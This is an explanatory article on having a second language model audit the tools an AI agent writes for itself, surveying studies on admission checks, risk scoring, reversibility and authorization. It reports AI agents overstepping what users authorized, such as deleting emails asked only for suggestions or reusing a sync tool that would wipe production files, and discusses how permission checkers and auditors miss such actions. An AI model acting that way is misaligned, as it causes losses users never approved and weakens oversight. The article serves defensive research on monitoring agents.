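# Using a second reasoning model to audit the tools an AI agent writes

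## Why agents write their own tools and why another model reads them

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. Most of its actions use tools. A tool is code that the model can call by name with inputs, such as a function that fetches a server's error logs. Developers normally write these functions in advance. OpenAI's tutorial *Build Your Own Code Interpreter* (2025) describes how the model can instead write them as it works, so that nobody has to foresee every question a user might ask. It also warns that models can produce harmful code with unintended consequences.

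One answer to that warning is to have a second model, the auditor, read the code before the agent may use it. The model that writes the code is the generator. The auditor's verdict informs admission, the decision to let a generated tool into the set that the agent may call. The auditor does semantic risk classification, which means sorting code by what it would do and whether anyone wanted that, rather than by the commands or words it contains. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering, are the obvious candidates, since the effect of a program often becomes clear only after one follows a value through many lines.

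### How a tool gets written and kept

*KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) describes an agent for managing Kubernetes, software that runs applications across groups of machines. Users type requests in plain English. When no existing tool fits, the system prompts GPT-4o to write a Python function. It runs the code in a sandbox, isolated from real systems, and then checks that the output has the correct form, matches the request and shows no signs of prohibited behavior such as unauthorized file access. If the output passes, the model writes a description of the function and its inputs, and the system adds the function to a permanent file so that every agent in the system can call it.

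Out of 200 test requests, 77 set off this process, and 63 of those (82%) ended with a new tool in the library. The paper reports a success rate of 93% because it counts the 14 failures against all 200 requests, most of which never needed a new tool. Writing the code took 8.4 seconds on average, and evaluating the test results took 0.003 seconds. No language model could have read the script in that time, so the evaluation is almost certainly a set of fixed rules. The design includes human approval at some points, including during tool creation, but it has no second model that reads the code for danger. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini list arbitrary code execution, data leakage and lasting malicious code among the open risks.

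*Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari, 2026) adds more models to the process. In its running example, a user asks for the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard calculation in linear algebra. The system has a function for multiplying matrices but none for finding eigenvalues.

1. A dispatcher, itself a language model, finds the gap and writes a short specification.
2. The model writes tests with expected answers, then a function to pass them. The new function can call the old multiplication function.
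3. The system runs the tests, and an "adjudicator" accepts the function or sends back corrections.
4. The model writes a second batch of tests, now with the code in view, and a second adjudicator rules on those results.
5. On acceptance the system stores the function, a descriptor by which the dispatcher can find it again, and a note on when to call it.

This worked in 51 of 55 runs across eleven problems, compared with 40 without the first round of tests and adjudication. Unlike an auditor, the adjudicator works from test results and judges whether the function gives the right answer. GPT-4.1 also plays every role. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that this risks "collusion" between tests and code. If the model misunderstands the request, it can write the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests pass. They did not evaluate security.

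*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu et al., 2026) describes how Amazon sped up an agent that diagnoses alarms at the loading docks of fulfillment centers. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points. It used to write new code for each one at every alarm, which took more than 100 model turns in the hardest cases. The new pipeline writes one tool per decision point ahead of time. A model first collects examples of real queries and responses, a tool-maker model drafts the tool, and the pipeline tests the draft against cases with known answers. A "reflector" then diagnoses the failures to guide the next draft, for up to three rounds. In the deployed library, 42 of the 44 tools passed every held-out case. The agent has since used the tools on more than 5,000 production alarms, and its median response time fell by 42%.

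Amazon's reflector reads generated code, but only to find out why an answer was wrong, and it is the same model as the tool-maker. People still decide whether to admit a new version, which goes live only after it passes the held-out cases and a manual review. A tool that worked when it was approved can still fail later. One data source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so 75 became 0.75, and a monitoring agent caught the problem only because the tool's outputs had shifted.

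The automated checks in these systems mostly establish whether a tool works. A function that deletes files reliably and reports success in the right format would do well on them. Because the tool is then stored, a bad decision persists. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that a self-generated tool has no external audit trail, and they argue that a dangerous tool tends to stay in the library if it proves useful. The second claim is an argument from how such systems select tools, not a measurement, but it is hard to see what would counteract that tendency without a review of the tools.

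### Three kinds of bad tool

An agent can write an insecure tool by accident. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study of how agents go wrong as they modify themselves, describes an agent that wrote a function to check whether a web address belongs to a given domain. The function compares only the end of the address, so it treats "malicious_example.com" as part of "example.com". This made no difference to the harmless request that prompted it, but the agent later reused the function to decide which addresses to trust. A reader with ordinary security training could have spotted the flaw from the code alone.

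A tool can also do more damage than the user wanted, even if its code has no flaw. In another of their cases, a user asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 to make a test directory of configuration files identical to the development directory. The agent wrote a tool that synchronizes two directories. The user then asked it to update a single database file in the production directory, and the agent picked the same tool, which would have deleted all the other configuration files there. Full synchronization was right for the first request, but for the second it was destructive, meaning that it would have caused loss that is hard to reverse, and it went beyond what the user had authorized. Because the tool's code is the same in both cases, an auditor that sees only the code cannot tell them apart.

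Lastly, a tool can contain malicious code, designed to steal data or open a back door. An agent can copy such code from a public repository while looking for something to build on. Malicious code is harder to spot than mistakes because whoever wrote it may have tried to hide it.

### What the misevolution experiments measured

Shao and colleagues tested both accidental flaws and malicious code. To test for accidental flaws, they built 25 cases, each around a different known type of software vulnerability. In every case the agent received two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one for unpacking an archive file. The second was security-sensitive. For example, the archive might now contain a file path crafted to overwrite something outside the target folder. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed whether the agent had behaved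 safely in the second task and, if not, whether the tool was flawed or the agent had misused a sound one.

| Model behind the agent | Unsafe overall | Fault in the tool | Fault in its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
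| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31% |

The result occurred in 65.5% of cases on average across the eight models. The "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is GPT-4o's rate alone, which is exactly 76%, or 19 of 25 cases. The second column of figures matters most for an auditor of generated code, because reading a tool at admission could at best have caught the 34.5% of cases where the tool was at fault. In another 31% of cases, the tool was sound but the agent left out a safety check around it. The cases target known weaknesses, so none of these rates measures how often everyday tools are unsafe.

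The judge deserves some trust. For each case, it had examples of vulnerable code to compare against, which an auditor in real use would lack. Human experts reviewed all the cases for two of the models and mostly agreed with the judge. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Qwen3-235B.

In the second experiment, the researchers planted harmful code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples. They told six models to package each project as a tool and counted how often a model noticed the danger and refused.

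| Model | Refused the malicious project |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27% |

The often-repeated figure of "nearly 93%" failure is therefore the result for the best of the six models. GPT-4o refused one sample out of 371. Much of this was due to the instructions, which told the models to read mainly the project's readme file and use the code only for reference, and did not mention safety. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to assess the project and refuse it if it looked unsafe, the refusal rate rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen2.5-72B improved noticeably less, which the researchers attributed to its weaker ability to analyze code.

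That jump is the study's best reason for having a separate model whose only job is to read the code. A model packaging a project tends to assume the project is fine. The same model can find most of the planted code when asked to look for it, though it still let through almost a third. All the models in both tables date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones read code far better, so the exact rates are out of date. The gap between models with and without a safety instruction may well persist in current models, but this study can't establish that.

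### What fixed rules and sandboxes leave over

Two older methods already catch some of the problems. One, static analysis, checks code against fixed rules without running it. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) includes among static analysis tools linters, which flag suspicious patterns, and taint analysers, which trace whether untrusted input can reach a sensitive operation. These tools are fast and produce the same result every time, and many of the accidental flaws in the 25 cases are of types that security engineers have long catalogued.

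A sandbox limits what code can reach but doesn't judge the code itself. OpenAI's tutorial runs generated code in a container with no network connection, no access to the host machine's files and a cap on the number of processes. It also splits the work between two agents. One can read the user's files but has only tools that a developer wrote, while the other writes code and stays inside the container. This setup is close to ideal for analyzing a spreadsheet, but it is not enough for an agent that manages live servers, because that agent's tools are useless unless they can eventually change those servers.

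A static rule can detect that the synchronization tool deletes files, but so do many tools that people want. A sandbox run on dummy directories would show the tool working as described. Finding the problem requires comparing what the code does with what the user asked for, which takes a reader that understands both. Shao and colleagues propose checking self-made tools with static analysis before admission, then having a judge model recheck them each time the agent reuses them in a new context. They did not test this proposal, and the safety instruction they did test applied only to outside projects.

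### Counting an auditor's mistakes

An auditor can let a dangerous tool through or block a harmless one. To see how the usual measures relate, suppose an auditor reads 1,000 generated tools, 50 of which are dangerous.

| | Auditor blocks | Auditor admits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tools | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless tools | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The false negative rate is the share of dangerous tools that the auditor lets through, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. Recall is the share of dangerous tools that it blocks, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless tools that it blocks, 95 out of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of blocked tools that are dangerous, 40 out of 135, or about 30%. About seven out of ten blocked tools are therefore harmless, even though the auditor is right about 90% of the harmless tools.

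Precision depends heavily on how common dangerous tools are. If half of the 1,000 tools in a test set are dangerous, the same auditor blocks 400 dangerous tools and 50 harmless ones, for a precision of 89%. Benchmarks often contain a far higher proportion of dangerous items than any real library would, so their precision figures are a poor guide to how many false alarms a user would face.

The experiment with planted code measured only recall, because all 371 samples were malicious. A model that refused every project would have scored 100%. The number of harmless projects the safety instruction would have blocked is unknown.

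Few published studies measure both kinds of error for a model that writes its own tools and a separate model that audits them. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) comes closest, though its tools are themselves safety checks. Most other error rates come from related tasks, such as reviewing an agent's actions one at a time or scanning agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts. These rates apply only partly to self-written tools, because a single action happens once, on a definite target, while a stored tool may run many times on inputs nobody has seen yet. Skills also differ from self-written tools because they usually have an outside author, who may be hostile.

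## Deciding what the auditor should count as destructive

Suppose an agent writes a tool that takes a folder name and deletes every file in that folder last changed more than 30 days ago. Before an auditor can judge this tool, the auditor's designers have to decide whether the verdict should be about effect, intent, or authorization. The effect is what changes when the code runs, in this case which files disappear and whether anyone can get them back. Intent is what the code's author was trying to achieve, which separates sabotage from a mistake. Authorization is what the user has permitted.

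Agents often exceed their authorization without causing harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent deletes some itself, and although the user loses only promotional emails, the request was for suggestions. Across 286 test tasks and 6,864 runs, agents exceeded their authorization 19.2% of the time. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so about as often when this caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%). An auditor that looked only for harm would miss the harmless cases. Risky actions can also be authorized. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) lists 40, such as resetting a locked-out user's password, that are legitimate only with verified authorization.

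### How much the code reveals

Reading the code tells the auditor only part of what a tool will do. The deletion tool's code shows the rule for choosing files, but the agent supplies the folder's name only when it calls the tool, and the code doesn't show whether a backup exists. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found that such circumstances can determine the outcome. When they closed a browser tab and then restored it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, although the test setups also differed in other ways.

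As the case of the synchronization tool showed, you can't tell from code alone whether an action is authorized. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of cases in which the user's request and the document the agent reads are identical. Only the background facts differ, such as whether a verified colleague wrote the document or what the user has permission to do. The agent should act in one case and refuse in the other. Without those facts, the inputs were identical, and ten models got both cases right in 5.8% of pairs through random variation. With the facts, they got both right in 49%. These models were deciding on their own actions, not auditing code. Newer models may well beat 49%, but no model can reliably give two different answers to the same input.

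### Published category schemes

The oldest kind of scheme is a list of software weaknesses, and the best known is the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of flaw. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* has a judge model check self-written tools against ten of the catalogue's categories. Such a list gives the auditor specific things to look for and suits accidental flaws, like the faulty web address check that Shao and colleagues describe. It helps little when sound code does something unwanted. A carefully written deletion tool contains no weakness, so it would pass the audit regardless of what the user had asked for.

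Capability classes group tools by what they can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a scanner for programs that offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for doing so. The scanner searches code and tool descriptions for keywords and can also run the program in a sandbox. It assigns classes such as writing files, running commands and connecting to the network, then uses a weighted sum to set a risk level from low to critical. The classes can be used directly to choose precautions. For example, a tool that only reads files can be given read-only access.

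They show much less about what a tool is for. On a benchmark of tools that carry hidden malicious instructions, the scanner rated 92.3% of samples low risk and the rest medium. In its sandbox tests, five deliberately vulnerable servers all scored 60.7 out of 100, though one only had outdated packages and another contained malicious tools. The nine classes in the benchmark results don't include a separate one for deletion, so the deletion tool would probably be put in the same class as one that saves a report. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that keyword matching flags harmless code and misses indirect calls.

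A danger score combines several kinds of evidence. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, score each action an agent proposes on six dimensions: the power of the tool, the sensitivity of its target, the danger of the command, recent risky behavior in the session, distrust of the agent or its workspace, and signs that someone has planted instructions in the material. With the weights from their high-security setting, the formula is:

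score = (0.40 × the highest of tool, target and command + 0.25 × session + 0.15 × distrust) × (1 + 0.70 × planted instructions ÷ 3)

Using only the highest of the command, tool and target scores avoids counting one deletion three times. Medium risk starts at a total of 0.50, high at 1.20 and critical at 1.80. An action that scores 2 for its command, no more than 2 for its tool or target, and 0 on the other three dimensions has a total of 0.8, which is medium. If its planted-instructions score is 3 instead of 0, the total rises to 1.36, which is high.

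The score is good for deciding which actions deserve a closer look, which is mainly how Wang and colleagues use it. Fixed rules and model reviewers can override it. None of the six dimensions measures what the user asked for; the system handles that separately, with an optional record of what the session's task requires. Three of the dimensions also describe the session or the material in it, so scoring a tool at admission would give an auditor little information about the agent's use of it a month later.

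### Sorting by whether the effect can be undone

Whether an action can be undone is the criterion closest to the ordinary meaning of "destructive". *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which agents write their own tools. Each tool declares which parts of the outside world it uses, such as local files or the network. Each part has a rating for how far its effects can be undone, from read-only to irreversible, and the tool takes the worst rating among the parts it uses. The system saves the old contents of files in the agent's own folders before changing them, so a tool that deletes files only in those folders would count as reversible and run without review. Deleting files elsewhere would count as irreversible.

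Other systems label actions by how reversible they are. According to Eisenach and colleagues, Magentic-UI's developers mark actions as always, maybe or never irreversible, and a proposal for an agent operating system classes them as reversible, compensable or irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) formally defines the latter three classes. An action is reversible if a second action can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but another action can reach an acceptable state, and irreversible if no such action exists or its cost is prohibitive.

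Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, shown here with a hypothetical version of the deletion tool for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Version of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Lists old files without deleting them |
| R1, restorable | A saved copy, the right to put it back, and no outsider who has seen the change | Saves a private copy of each file first |
| R2, compensable | A further action with an acceptable result at a known cost | Deletes only files that a program can regenerate |
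| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deletes files that an administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Deletes the only copies |

These classes are testable, since an engineer can delete a file, restore it and compare the result, but they are still hard to apply consistently. When Sufi reviewed the draft labels with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. This is weak evidence of how often people would disagree, because it comes from one reviewer who saw AI suggestions. But many of the differences came from unsettled questions, such as who would have to carry out the recovery.

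Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that reversibility also doesn't show whether an action was authorized. L3M partly addresses this by allowing an irreversible action without review if a person has limited its reach in advance, for instance by naming the servers to which an agent may send code. But the person may still not have wanted an action that stays within those limits. Eisenach and colleagues note that an action in a low-risk class stays there even if the agent takes it for a bad reason.

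### Yes, no or uncertain

The simplest verdict is safe or unsafe, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* defines its task this way. A binary verdict makes errors easy to count, and the next step only has to admit or block the tool. But the auditor has to decide by itself how much risk is too much, and readers can't tell from the verdict whether a tool is harmless or is dangerous but authorized by the user.

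Graded levels move that decision into a policy that someone has to write. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting the agent act freely at R0 and act but notify the user at R1. At R2 they would have it ask or draw on a budget approved in advance, at R3 ask every time, and at R4 never act on its own.

A grade works best when it measures one thing. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the models that approve or block actions in three coding agents. The one in OpenAI's Codex rates authorization and risk separately, then combines them. In one run, it gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, despite the low authorization rating. For 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible,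 limited or small. A policy can prevent this by requiring the model to block unauthorized actions, whatever their risk.

A third answer, "uncertain", is useful only if somebody can resolve it. ClawSentry can allow, block or defer an action, but in unattended tests it treats every deferral as a block. In L3M, a reviewing model labels each action safe or "wild", and the agent may defend an action labeled wild. If they still disagree, a person decides. If nobody is present, the system applies a preset answer, which by default is to reject the action. In a test on 37 programming tasks that used preset answers, 2.4% of reviewed actions ended in such a disagreement.

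Asking a person to approve every action doesn't work well. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests that many people approve them out of habit. An auditor that answers "uncertain" should therefore name the missing fact, such as who owns the files, so that the next step can be to look it up or ask the user a specific question.

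### One tool and three situations

The original deletion tool saves no copies. If no backup exists either, its effect is R4 in each of these situations, but the right verdict differs.

| Situation | Has the user permitted it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks to delete files older than 30 days from a private folder | Yes | Admit for that folder |
| The user says only "free up space" | Unclear | Uncertain: ask which files can go |
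| The user asks for the 30-day deletion, but colleagues also keep files in the folder | Only for the user's own files | Block, unless the user has authority over the rest |

In the private folder, the deletion is destructive, but it is what the user wants. The auditor still has to check that the code matches the request, for example that it doesn't clear subfolders the user never mentioned. It should also tie its approval to this folder, because a stored tool can receive a different folder the next time it runs. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 published security advisories for three agent products and found that in 12 of them, an approval did not cover the effect the system carried out.

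A request to "free up space" doesn't say what the agent may delete. The user may have meant temporary files and not want to lose old photographs. Yang and colleagues gave agents maintenance tasks that described their targets more or less precisely. When the request named the target, at most 3% of requests led an agent to propose something out of scope. With the broadest descriptions, the figure was between 31% and 75%, depending on the agent. If the auditor can only answer yes or no, it should block a tool that deletes old files in response to such a vague request, since asking the user an unnecessary question is better than losing files they wanted. The generator could then write the R0 version, which lists the old files and lets the user choose.

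The shared folder is a harder case because the request is explicit and the user may be technically able to delete everything in it. Yang and colleagues report a very similar case, in which a user asked an agent to clean up old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting another user's files. The checker approved the deletion at first, but blocked it when the researchers added a rule limiting the task to the user's own files.

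Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. When the researchers stated the rules, the three checkers approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer permitted ones. The researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, so these results are close to a best case, and real users will often forget to mention something. An auditor deciding whether to admit a generated tool faces the same problem of unstated rules, and it may not yet have information about which folder the tool will receive.

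A backup would help less in the shared folder than in the private one. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the saved original. The later edits were lost every time. Restoring a whole shared folder could likewise erase the work of colleagues who had kept using it. If the folder sits on a server outside the agent system's control, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) would count the deletion as irreversible in any case.

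### Judging effects or judging intent

The main argument for judging effects is that engineers can test them by running a tool on dummy files in a sandbox and comparing the files before and after. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents under attack and also had a judge model assess the agents' written responses to the same tasks. Across 12,000 matched cases, the sandbox recorded 347 harms, 291 of them in cases where the judge had found the written response acceptable. The responses and the sandbox runs came from separate model calls, so the judge was not assessing the behavior that caused the harm. Even so, acceptable written responses were a poor guide to what the same model would do with real tools. However, a sandbox test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

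Intent matters because mistakes and attacks need different responses. If a tool sends private files to the wrong address by mistake, the generator can correct it. If someone planted that code, the operator also needs to find out where it came from and recheck everything else the agent took from the same source. But the effect is the same in both cases, and an auditor can only infer intent. Scanners of agent skills already confuse insecure code with malicious code.

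Looking for bad intent would also miss much of the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), and every out-of-scope action that Yang and colleagues recorded came from a harmless request. It therefore makes more sense for the auditor to admit or reject a tool based on its effect and authorization, and to report suspected malice separately. The exception is code that shows clear signs of malice but does no harm in testing, which the auditor should also reject because a clean run on dummy files is weak evidence of safety when the code's author may have wanted it to pass.

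## From generated code to an admitted tool

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, identifies checking new skills before admission as the main obstacle to libraries that agents extend themselves, because writing the skills is no longer the hard part. The fullest published account of such a check is *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, which describes a system called EVOLVE. The tools EVOLVE writes are themselves safety checks on another agent. Each is a Python function that takes a user's request and the agent's planned action as text and returns True if it detects a risk. One looks for signs that an agent is about to send health data by unprotected email. EVOLVE stores the tools that pass its audit and reuses them on later requests.

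### The steps from draft to library

In the paper's notation, Q is the user's request, τ the agent's planned actions, C the circumstances and R the category of risk. Each function f is a call to a language model with its own instructions, except the run in step 3, which normally executes real code.

1. An analysis step decides whether the request calls for a tool at all. If it does, the generator writes one: G = f_gen(Q, τ, C, R).
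2. A model searches the library for a similar tool in the same risk category, T_sim, and merges the two: G' = f_fuse(G, T_sim, R). If there is no match, G' is simply the new draft.
3. The system runs the tool and the agent's planned actions in a sandbox, by default a Docker container. It records the results as execution evidence, E_G' for the tool and E_τ for the actions.
4. The auditor reads the tool and returns a verdict D, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, together with a vulnerability report V.
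5. If D = 0, the auditor itself writes a repaired version, G'' = f_repair(G', V), and audits that. It makes at most three such attempts.
6. The system adds the tool to the library if D = 1 and discards it if the third repair also fails.

A single tool can therefore go through four audits and three repairs, or seven model calls.

A merged tool needs its own audit because merging changes code that has already passed one. A function that lists files across a whole disk is harmless, and so is one that deletes a single temporary file, but a careless merger of the two could delete files across the disk. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, treats every merged skill as a new candidate that must pass the admission check again, and EVOLVE does the same. However, EVOLVE's formula for updating the library only adds tools, so if the program follows it, the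 older version stays available alongside the merged one.

Admission can also be provisional. The survey describes libraries that admit a skill as tentative or put it in quarantine. One system reverses a tentative change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. EVOLVE has no such trial period. In one test with GPT-4o, its library grew from 21 to 84 tools while the reuse rate rose from 56% to 82%, so a flaw that got past the audit could affect many later decisions.

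### What the auditor looks for

The auditor checks each tool against ten categories from the Common Weakness Enumeration, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Categories on EVOLVE's list |
|---|---|
| Outside text that runs as a command | Operating system commands; database commands; other instructions |
| Weak permission checks | No authentication for a critical function; access to other people's data through an identifier that the user controls |
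| Exposed data | Sensitive data in log files; sensitive data stored as plain text |
| Memory and type errors | Writing outside the allotted memory; treating data as the wrong type |
| Unsafe links | Redirecting users to untrusted websites |

The list suits web applications better than small Python tools. It includes memory errors, which are rare in plain Python because the language manages memory automatically. It omits path traversal, in which an input leads a program to files outside the intended folder, although *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) reports 14 cases of it in one set of AI-written patches. It also omits deleting more than the user wanted. The instructions limit the auditor to these ten categories and the correctness of the code's logic. Because the auditor also receives the user's request, it could treat excessive deletion as a logic error, but the instructions don't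 require this.

EVOLVE's developers also gave the generator the list and told it to avoid these weaknesses. It often failed, and they think this is because it concentrated on whether the tool detects risks and neglected the security of the tool itself. The problem extends beyond EVOLVE. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) tested seven popular models and found that all of them wrote vulnerable code. Most of the vulnerabilities were rated critical or high in severity.

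The paper leaves unclear how much evidence from the container run reaches the auditor. It describes the auditor as reviewing both the code and the execution evidence, but the audit instructions in the appendix have places only for the request, the planned actions and the code. The pseudocode does pass the evidence to the first audit, but it doesn't rerun repaired tools before auditing them, so a repaired version could enter the library without ever having run. Where no container is available, a language model predicts what the tool would do, which is much weaker evidence than a run.

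Even a real run mainly shows whether a tool works. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls AI-written patches "silent failure candidates" when they pass the available functional checks but later security checks flag them. For some narrow properties, a mathematical proof can go further. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes an audit that uses Z3, an automated prover, to establish three safety properties of generated industrial control code for every valid input. The audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds, fast enough to filter programs before they enter a pool of candidates. However, the audit itself had bugs, including one that used outdated values for code it couldn't translate, which let the prover approve 63 programs on one requirement.

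### How many flawed tools the audit caught

On average, over 20% of the first drafts by DeepSeek and GPT-4o contained at least one of the ten weaknesses. The rate was highest for GPT-4o on smart-device tasks, where half of the drafts were vulnerable. After audit and repair, the share of vulnerable tools fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek on programming tasks, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o on finance tasks. The developers single out these two examples and describe the reduction as generally more than half.

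A language model produced these figures by checking the tools against the same ten categories the auditor uses. Alone, they would be weak evidence, since a repair might pass the model's check without fixing the code. But the developers also had four outside security researchers inspect samples of tools without seeing the model's verdicts. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers inspected 120 first drafts and 120 tools taken after the repair stage. The combined results for the three benchmarks are as follows.

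| | First drafts | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tools inspected | 360 | 360 |
| Vulnerable, according to the researchers | 86 (24%) | 26 (7%) |
| Vulnerable tools that the model missed | 12 | 6 |
| Sound tools that the model flagged | 15 | 5 |
| Model's false negative rate | 14% | 23% |
| Model's false positive rate | 5.5% | 1.5% |

The human check supports the main result, because the researchers also judged that the share of vulnerable tools fell by about 70%. It also gives a rare direct estimate of how often a model misses weaknesses in generated tools, which was about one in seven among first drafts. The higher miss rate after repair is based on only 26 vulnerable tools and could be due to chance. It could also be real, since the loop repairs the flaws the model detects, so those that remain are more likely to be ones it misses.

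The paper doesn't specify whether the post-repair samples include tools that EVOLVE later discards. If they do, and the system threw out the 25 that the model still flagged, 6 of the remaining 335 tools would be vulnerable, or just under 2%. If the samples contain only admitted tools, about 7% of the library is vulnerable.

The developers emphasize that the model and the researchers agreed on 91–98% of tools, depending on the benchmark and stage. But most of the tools were sound, so a model that approved everything would have agreed with the researchers on 76% of first drafts and 93% of tools after repair. A separate test of the instructions used 450 cases, half safe and half unsafe, and agreement with human experts was only 80–83%. That test combined tool audits with EVOLVE's final verdicts on the agent's actions, so it doesn't isolate the auditor, but it suggests that agreement is lower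 when a smaller share of the tools is sound.

One of the paper's examples appears to include false alarms. A user asks an agent to analyze their genetic data for Alzheimer's risk and share the results with their doctor, and the generator writes the email check mentioned earlier. The paper lists three faults in the first draft: it puts sensitive data in log files, it fails to block sensitive parameters, and one of its search patterns contains an error. But the function shown in the appendix writes no logs, and the supposed error, an extra backslash, makes no difference in Python. If that code is complete, at least two of the three faults were not real, and the auditor rewrote working code partly to fix them.

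### How far the results carry over to other tools

EVOLVE's headline result, a 22% gain in average F1 score, measures how well the whole system judges whether an agent's actions are safe, not the effect of auditing its tools. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The 22 appears to be the difference between EVOLVE's score of about 0.89 and the next-best method's score of about 0.67, averaged over three benchmarks and four models. The developers report that F1 falls from 0.91 to 0.64 without the analysis step and to 0.89 without merging, but they give no result for the system without the audit. They also found that a fixed library of finished tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 78% on 252 cases. This shows that the tools are useful, but measuring how much the audit contributed would require a comparison with an unaudited library.

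The audit figures apply to an unusually low-risk kind of tool. A safety check reads two pieces of text and returns True or False, so it has little reason to delete files, move money or change a server. Other generated tools are often written to do these things. An auditor of those tools has to decide whether a powerful action is what the user wanted, and neither the model nor the human researchers assessed that. The 14% miss rate is therefore an estimate for known coding weaknesses and can't be applied to destructive tools in general.

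EVOLVE's audit is only partly independent, though its developers describe it as independent. In each experiment, the same underlying model does the writing, merging, auditing and repairing, with different instructions for each role. A separate call gives the auditor a fresh start, but its knowledge and blind spots stay the same. The models tested are also now well behind the best. A current model would probably write fewer flawed drafts and find more of the flaws, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

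### The file-deleting tool in the same loop

Suppose a user wants to clear old exports from a private folder with the tool from the previous section, which deletes files that have not changed for 30 days. EVOLVE's developers did not test such a tool, but applying their published steps to this example illustrates where the loop would help and where it would not.

The generator's first draft takes the name of any folder on the machine and deletes the old files in that folder. The library already has a tool that lists old files in a folder and all its subfolders, so the system merges the two. The merged tool also deletes old files in subfolders, which the user never requested. In the container, it runs on a dummy copy of the exports folder, deletes the old files, keeps the new ones and reports no errors. The evidence looks good because the run used the intended folder and the dummy copy had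 no subfolders.

The auditor could accept or reject the draft. The code runs no outside text as a command, writes no logs and stores no data. The closest category is access to other people's data through an identifier that the user controls, which applies only if the auditor counts a folder name as such an identifier. If it doesn't, it will return D = 1, and the unrestricted tool will enter the library. If it does, it will return D = 0, with a report V stating that the function accepts any folder and never checks whose files it deletes.

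In the second case, the auditor writes the repair. The repaired tool works only in the exports folder. It finds the full path of any folder it receives, compares that path with the exports folder, and refuses everything else. The second audit then receives both the old and new versions and judges the new one. Its instructions add a warning against over-protection, which could make the auditor more lenient, though the developers did not measure this. The instructions don't include the report V, so the second audit has to rediscover the original problem before it can confirm that the repair solved it. If the auditor approves the new version, D = 1 and the system admits the tool.

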